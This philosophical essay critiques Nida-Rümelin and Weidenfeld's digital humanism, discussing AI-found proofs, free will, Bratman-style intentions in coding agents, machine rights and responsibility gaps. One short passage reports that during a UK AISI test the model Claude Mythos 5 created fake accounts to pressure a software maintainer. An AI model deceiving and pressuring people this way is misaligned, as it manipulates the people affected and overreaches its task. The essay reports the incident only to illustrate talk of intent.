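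Weak AI does not imply determinism either. Software can use random numbers, and a program might simulate a creature whose behaviour is partly random. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that many systems work with probabilities, and reply that unpredictable behaviour is not freedom. That may be true, but it does not help the argument from innovation, which treated unpredictability as the sign that something is new.

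### Proofs by machines

AI systems did a good deal of new mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which took a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report by Konstantin Kakaes that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct. They had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the right statement, and several independent checkers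 had accepted it.

These results count against the argument from innovation. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld insist that neural networks are algorithmic, yet such systems produced proofs that nobody knew before. The single-prompt results are clearer evidence than the Riemann proof, which, as Kakaes points out, took months of expert-guided work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nida-Rümelin could reply that the models learned from human mathematics, but so did every human mathematician, and he does not deny them innovation for that reason.

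Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also remark that no algorithm can check the correctness of hypotheses for us. No algorithm can do so for every hypothesis, but an algorithm can check any fully formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities had programs check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in only about a day.

None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem, which allows a formal system to prove difficult theorems. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem of a fixed formal system. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. But human mathematicians are no better placed in practice. Almost everything they have proved also follows from standard axioms, and nobody has identified a truth of arithmetic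 that people have established and no machine could.

One can still ask whether anything in the machine understood the proof. Torres notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and cites Kakaes's prediction that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. If the machine lacks insight, that is an objection to strong AI but not to weak AI, which concerns only whether software can match human performance.

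### Whose algorithm?

The appeal to Gödel is also hard to reconcile with the argument Nida-Rümelin borrows from Searle's 1990 paper, that a computer follows an algorithm only because its users interpret it that way. To apply Gödel's theorem to a machine, one has to say which formal system the machine embodies. If that depends on its users rather than on physics, the same machine could embody different systems for different users, each with its own unprovable sentence. The machine would then have Gödelian limits only relative to a description. Searle allowed that people too can be described as running programs, and under such a description they would have the same kind of limit.

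Nida-Rümelin could answer that a computer's causal structure determines which algorithm it runs. Gödel's theorem would then have a definite algorithm to apply to, but he would have to abandon Searle's argument. This answer would also raise the question of whether a brain's causal structure determines an algorithm in the same way.

A better answer is that weak AI is a thesis about machines as their users interpret them. Someone who says that software can simulate a mathematician means that people would read its output as mathematics. Gödel's theorem can apply to the output under that interpretation, without any assumption about what the circuits are in themselves. This removes the inconsistency from the case against weak AI, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would still need another basis for their claim that software follows an algorithm while humans do not.

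## Does the machine view misread both people and software?

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue, without relying on Gödel, that people weigh reasons and act on them, while software carries out what others have laid down. They accuse their opponents of getting both wrong. *Animism* is their name for ascribing a mind to software that has none, and *mechanism* is the view that people, or the world as a whole, work like a machine.

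### From animism to mechanism

In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin connects the two mistakes. He argues that people who take ChatGPT for a knowledgeable and benevolent adviser are animists, and that their animism "tips over" into mechanism once they see themselves as digital machines too. He does not spell out this step, but his reasoning is probably that if a chatbot really understands questions, and does so by computing, then understanding is a kind of computing, and human understanding may be computing as well. Nida-Rümelin thinks this would leave no open-ended deliberation or personal responsibility.

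Logically, one mistake does not lead to the other, because someone can believe that a chatbot has a mind and also that no mind, human or artificial, is merely a machine. In the bidt interview, Nida-Rümelin compares today's animists to the ancients who took lightning for a punishment from Zeus, but that belief did not lead the ancients to see people as mere natural forces. Someone who thinks that people and chatbots both compute can still believe in deliberation. Cappelen and Dever point out that a correct low-level description of a chatbot does not exclude a higher-level one, and the same is true of people.

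The diagnosis is more plausible as a claim about culture, and others share it. The Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues in *In Defence of the Human Being* (2021) that people humanise their machines while coming to think of themselves in terms of machines. However, Fuchs bases the difference between people and machines on life and the body, and holds that only living beings can be conscious. Nida-Rümelin bases it on reasons, and he and Weidenfeld see no principled argument for restricting minds to biological matter. Nida-Rümelin gives no evidence that people who credit chatbots with minds come to think less of their own freedom.

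Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also find mechanistic thinking in neuroscience. A scan may show which part of the brain is active when someone decides to drink a cup of coffee, and some neuroscientists conclude that the brain, not the person, made the decision. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld rightly call this a fallacy, because a correlation does not show that the brain activity caused the action. But a mechanist does not need this inference and can say instead that the brain activity is the person's deciding, seen from outside.

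### Authors of their lives

*Human authorship* is Nida-Rümelin's term for the capacity to shape one's life by weighing reasons. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin build the idea from three definitions. Reason is the ability to appropriately weigh reasons for actions, beliefs and attitudes. Freedom is being able to follow the reasons one has found to be better. People are responsible for exactly what they have reasons for, including their actions, their beliefs and some of their feelings.

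They give the example of a bus passenger who falls on someone. If she falls because the driver brakes hard, her fall is mere behaviour, and physics explains it. If she lets herself fall on him, she is acting, and he can demand a justification. Every action, they say, carries out a decision, and a decision ends a process of weighing reasons, which may be very short. The outcome is open until then, and they write that if the content of a decision is fixed before anyone makes it, it is not a decision.

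On this view, reasons differ from desires. If Peter has promised to help Fritz move house, he still has a reason to help when he no longer feels like it. This is why Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that authorship requires more than finding the best means to a given end. As authors of their lives, people also choose their ends and, over time, help to form their own characters.

They therefore reject *compatibilism*, the view that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. As they describe it, compatibilists count people as free if they can do what they wish, wherever those wishes came from. They object that this does not fit our image of ourselves, because nobody who weighs reasons can believe that the result was settled beforehand.

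Many compatibilists ask for more than that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that free people also have the will they want to have. An addict who hates the craving that moves him is not free in this sense, although he does what he most strongly desires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tied responsibility to a process that responds to reasons, so that a person would have acted differently given a good enough reason. Both conditions could hold in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can add that an outcome fixed through deliberation differs from one that would happen whatever the person thought. If the laws of nature determine that Peter will help Fritz, they do so partly through his thinking about the promise. He doesn't know the result until he has finished thinking, which is enough to explain why it seems open to him.

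Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin discuss a thought experiment based on Frankfurt's work. A neurosurgeon monitors someone's brain and will intervene if she is about to make the wrong decision. She makes the right one by herself, so the surgeon does nothing. She seems responsible, although she could not have decided otherwise. They answer that her responsibility depends on when the surgeon would step in. If he would do so only after her decision, she was free to choose between two options. If he steps in while she is still deliberating, the decision is his and she is not responsible. But in the case described, he never steps in. They say she is responsible because she decided of her own accord. A follower of Frankfurt would agree, and would conclude that she did not need a second option to be responsible.

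Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's other reply to determinism is that modern physics is irreducibly probabilistic, and that even Newton's was not fully deterministic. This may remove an objection to freedom, but chance alone does not make anyone free. A radioactive atom is not autonomous just because nobody can predict when it will decay. They make the same point about machines when they say that Agent Smith, a self-copying program in the *Matrix* films, is unpredictable only because it is random. Adding a random-number generator to a program introduces chance into its behavior, but does not make it weigh reasons.

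That is right, but it applies to neurons too. If earlier states and chance account for everything a brain does, then human freedom must be compatible with that, as compatibilists say, or it does not exist. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's argument requires reasons to contribute something more, and they compare people to the "unmoved mover" of medieval theology, which sets things in motion without being set in motion. Some philosophers defend this kind of freedom. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin put the burden of proof on those who deny it, since our image of ourselves as free is so deeply rooted. That is a reasonable defence of ordinary moral life but a weak argument against machines, because our feeling of freedom is little evidence of what happens in a computer.

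### What a spam filter does

In the interview, Staudacher accepts talk of a spam filter's "decisions" only as a metaphor. He says the result of a real decision is not known in advance, whereas an algorithm's rules already exist, whether a programmer wrote them or training produced them.

Software can follow fixed rules without anyone knowing the outcome in advance. A spam filter, for example, might score each email using weights learned from messages that people had labelled. The word "invoice" adds 1.2 points, a link to an unfamiliar site adds 1.5, and a known sender subtracts 2. Any email that scores above 1 goes into the spam folder. An email from a colleague with the word "invoice" and an unfamiliar link scores 0.7 and reaches the inbox. The rule was complete before the email arrived, but nobody knew the result, and nobody had chosen the weights one by one.

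Staudacher could reply that the rule and the email together determine the outcome, whether or not anyone knows it. That is true, but if human deliberation follows laws of nature, a person's brain and circumstances may determine her decision in the same sense. The argument then separates people from software only if human deliberation does not follow such laws, which is the point in dispute with the compatibilist.

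The conclusion about the filter is still right, but for a different reason. The filter applies one standard and cannot consider whether it is a good one. Unless someone has built in an exception, it can't let an email through on the grounds that a mistake would be more serious this time. In his article on digital humanism, Staudacher similarly writes that even ChatGPT and AlphaZero only fulfil goals set from outside and cannot question them. He and Nida-Rümelin call the ability to choose means to a given goal weak autonomy, and the ability to set one's own goals strong autonomy. They describe Georg, a nurse who grows dissatisfied with the health system and retrains as a gardener. A care robot could be reprogrammed for gardening but would not choose that change itself. The Viennese philosopher Ludwig Nagl defends digital humanism with a similar distinction from Kant, between instrumental rationality,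 which finds means, and practical reason, which also judges ends.

The claim is plainly true of AlphaZero, which only plays board games and has no way to question whether winning matters. Language models are harder to classify. A chatbot may refuse to write a misleading advertisement, explain what is wrong with it and suggest an honest one. Outwardly, at least, this is questioning a goal. Staudacher could reply that training fixed this response too, and that the reasons are not the chatbot's own. He and Nida-Rümelin hold that an agent must make its reasons its own by weighing them.

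Upbringing and evolution have shaped human reasons too. Dennett argues that human intentions are as derivative as a chess program's because they come from natural selection. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin answer that programmers put the goal of winning into the machine from outside, whereas evolution only favoured intentions, or early forms of them, that organisms already had. But much of the training of present models also works by favouring what is already there. In reinforcement learning, the model produces various responses, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the successful ones. If an organism's intentions can be its own even though selection shaped them, it is hard to see why selection alone should rule out the same for a model.

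### Intentions in a long task

In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude had rewritten Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, in another programming language. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Whether Claude intended anything while doing this work depends on what an intention is.

For Dennett, a system has intentions if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well and anyone who ignored the pattern would miss something real. An engineer who expects the agent to repair a failing test before moving on is relying on what it is trying to do and what it has found out. Calculating the same prediction from the model's billions of internal numbers would be hopeless. Claude had intentions by this standard. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin would reply, as they do about chess computers, that one can just say the machine does whatever suits the goal its users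 gave it. That description works fairly well for chess, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do during an 11-day programming task unless one adds what the agent has learned about the code and which approach it has adopted, which look much like beliefs and intentions.

Even a thermostat passes a simple version of Dennett's test, though. The American philosopher Michael Bratman sets a stricter standard for intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He describes an intention as a commitment to a plan whose details are not all settled. It leads a person to work out how to carry out the plan, rules out options that conflict with it, and stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider. A desire need not do any of this. Someone can want, for example, to spend the same evening at the cinema and at home.

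Coding agents commonly write down a plan, break it into smaller tasks and revise it when something fails. Suppose an agent decides how it will translate a certain kind of memory management. If it works out later steps from that choice, rejects edits that conflict with it, and reopens it only when tests reveal a problem, the choice functions as an intention in Bratman's sense. If the agent switches to another method whenever its notes are out of view, it has only followed a written instruction. An experimenter could test this by removing the choice from the notes and checking whether the agent still keeps to it. Even if it does, one could object that Bratman was describing creatures that already have beliefs and desires, and Nida-Rümelin could say that the agent merely simulates the three roles of an intention. But he would then have to explain what a commitment is beyond filling those roles.

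On Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher's account, Claude had no intentions during those 11 days, because its aim came from its users and it did not weigh whether Bun was worth rewriting. That standard seems too strict. A human programmer assigned the same job may never ask whether it is worthwhile, but still intends to finish a module by Friday. Strong autonomy is plausibly necessary for being the author of one's life, but people intend many things without exercising it.

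AI developers sometimes use the language of intention too. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which seems to presuppose intent.

### The scrapped computer

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue from how people treat computers. Even people who claim that a computer does not differ from a human brain switch off their computers and throw them away "without shedding a tear". They write that anyone can maintain such a view only in philosophy seminars. If software were conscious, its use would need strict regulation at once. The software would have human rights, its owners would not be allowed to delete it, even painlessly, and its developers could no longer alter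 it at will.

Such rights would make much of today's AI development impossible, since developers constantly alter, copy and retire their models. So people who deny that AI has a mind can be friendlier to the technology than those who believe it has one. The title of Nida-Rümelin's chapter in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir*, edited by Schmiedchen, von Gernler and colleagues (2026), presents digital humanism as "the paradox of the AI-friendly anti-AI position".

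The argument is a good test of sincerity, since anyone who calls a system a person and deletes it the same afternoon either does not believe the claim or needs to explain the deletion. It is weak evidence about minds, because what people do with computers reveals what they believe about computers, and they may be wrong. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves read the robots in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* as a metaphor for enslaved African Americans, whose owners also treated them as tools, and whose humanity never depended on what the owners believed. The burden of granting rights to machines also does not show that there is nobody to hold them. Their fear that crediting machines with human abilities would destroy the ethos behind human rights is a reason for caution before believing in machine minds, but it is not a reason to think there are none.

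The step from consciousness to human rights is also too quick by their own standards. They accept that animals can suffer and that the law lets people kill them painlessly. A conscious program that could not weigh reasons would seem to belong with the animals, and would need protection from suffering before it needed the right to vote. Erich Prem, a philosopher and AI researcher in Vienna, discusses a relevant criticism from post-humanism in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). Post-humanists distrust a picture of the world that puts the rational human being at the centre and treats everything else as an instrument. Even without accepting their whole outlook, one can doubt that every being must be either a person or a tool.

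Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's factual premise, that there had been no serious initiative to grant software rights because of its sentience, is also dated. It may still be true of full legal rights, but some developers now take the welfare of AI systems seriously. Anthropic began a research programme on it in April 2025. That August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the models it had released and to interview them before retiring them. In January 2026, in its new constitution for Claude, the company treated the model's moral status as an open question. Hahne (2025), in *Die Fehlleitung der KI-Diskussion* ("The misdirection of the AI debate"), responds as a digital humanist to the suggestion that AI might one day deserve a worker's protections. Hahne finds the discussion all the more astonishing because the technology industry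 has worsened the exploitation of human workers.

When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested, some of them in open grief, that the company soon restored it for paying customers. Nida-Rümelin would call this animism. Neither the grief for GPT-4o nor the absence of grief for a scrapped laptop is evidence of whether the machine had a mind.

### Who answers for what AI does?

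The charge of animism reflects a practical worry that people will blame their machines. Andreas Matthias, whose view of chess programs Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject, gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and changes its behaviour. If it causes harm that no one could have foreseen, perhaps no human is at fault. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and would hold some machines liable. In 2017, the European Parliament asked for a study of whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons", with a fund to pay for the damage they cause.

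Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that the law already makes people liable in some cases even when they are not at fault. They add that a compensation fund doesn't require an electronic person either, and that people would have to pay into the fund anyway because the machine has no money. These are good answers, but they would be just as good if the machine had intentions. An employer can be liable for what an employee does on purpose, and someone who hires a burglar shares the guilt for the burglary even though the burglar also intended it.

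In a keynote on Silicon Valley ideology, Nida-Rümelin insists on the "exclusivity of human responsibility". This requires that AI systems not be responsible agents. But he holds that responsibility requires strong autonomy, so he could concede that a coding agent has intentions in Bratman's sense and still deny that it is responsible for anything. Denying that it has intentions would also leave open which of the developers, operators and users a court should order to pay.

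The philosopher Jörg Noller proposes that AI is an extension of human agency, working towards purposes that people have given it, rather than an independent agent or a mere tool. This view fits the rewriting of Bun, where people set the goal and supervised the work while Claude found the means. It fits the unforeseen cases less well, because when an agent does something that no one involved wanted, it is unclear whose agency it has extended. Someone still has to decide in advance who will be liable in such cases.
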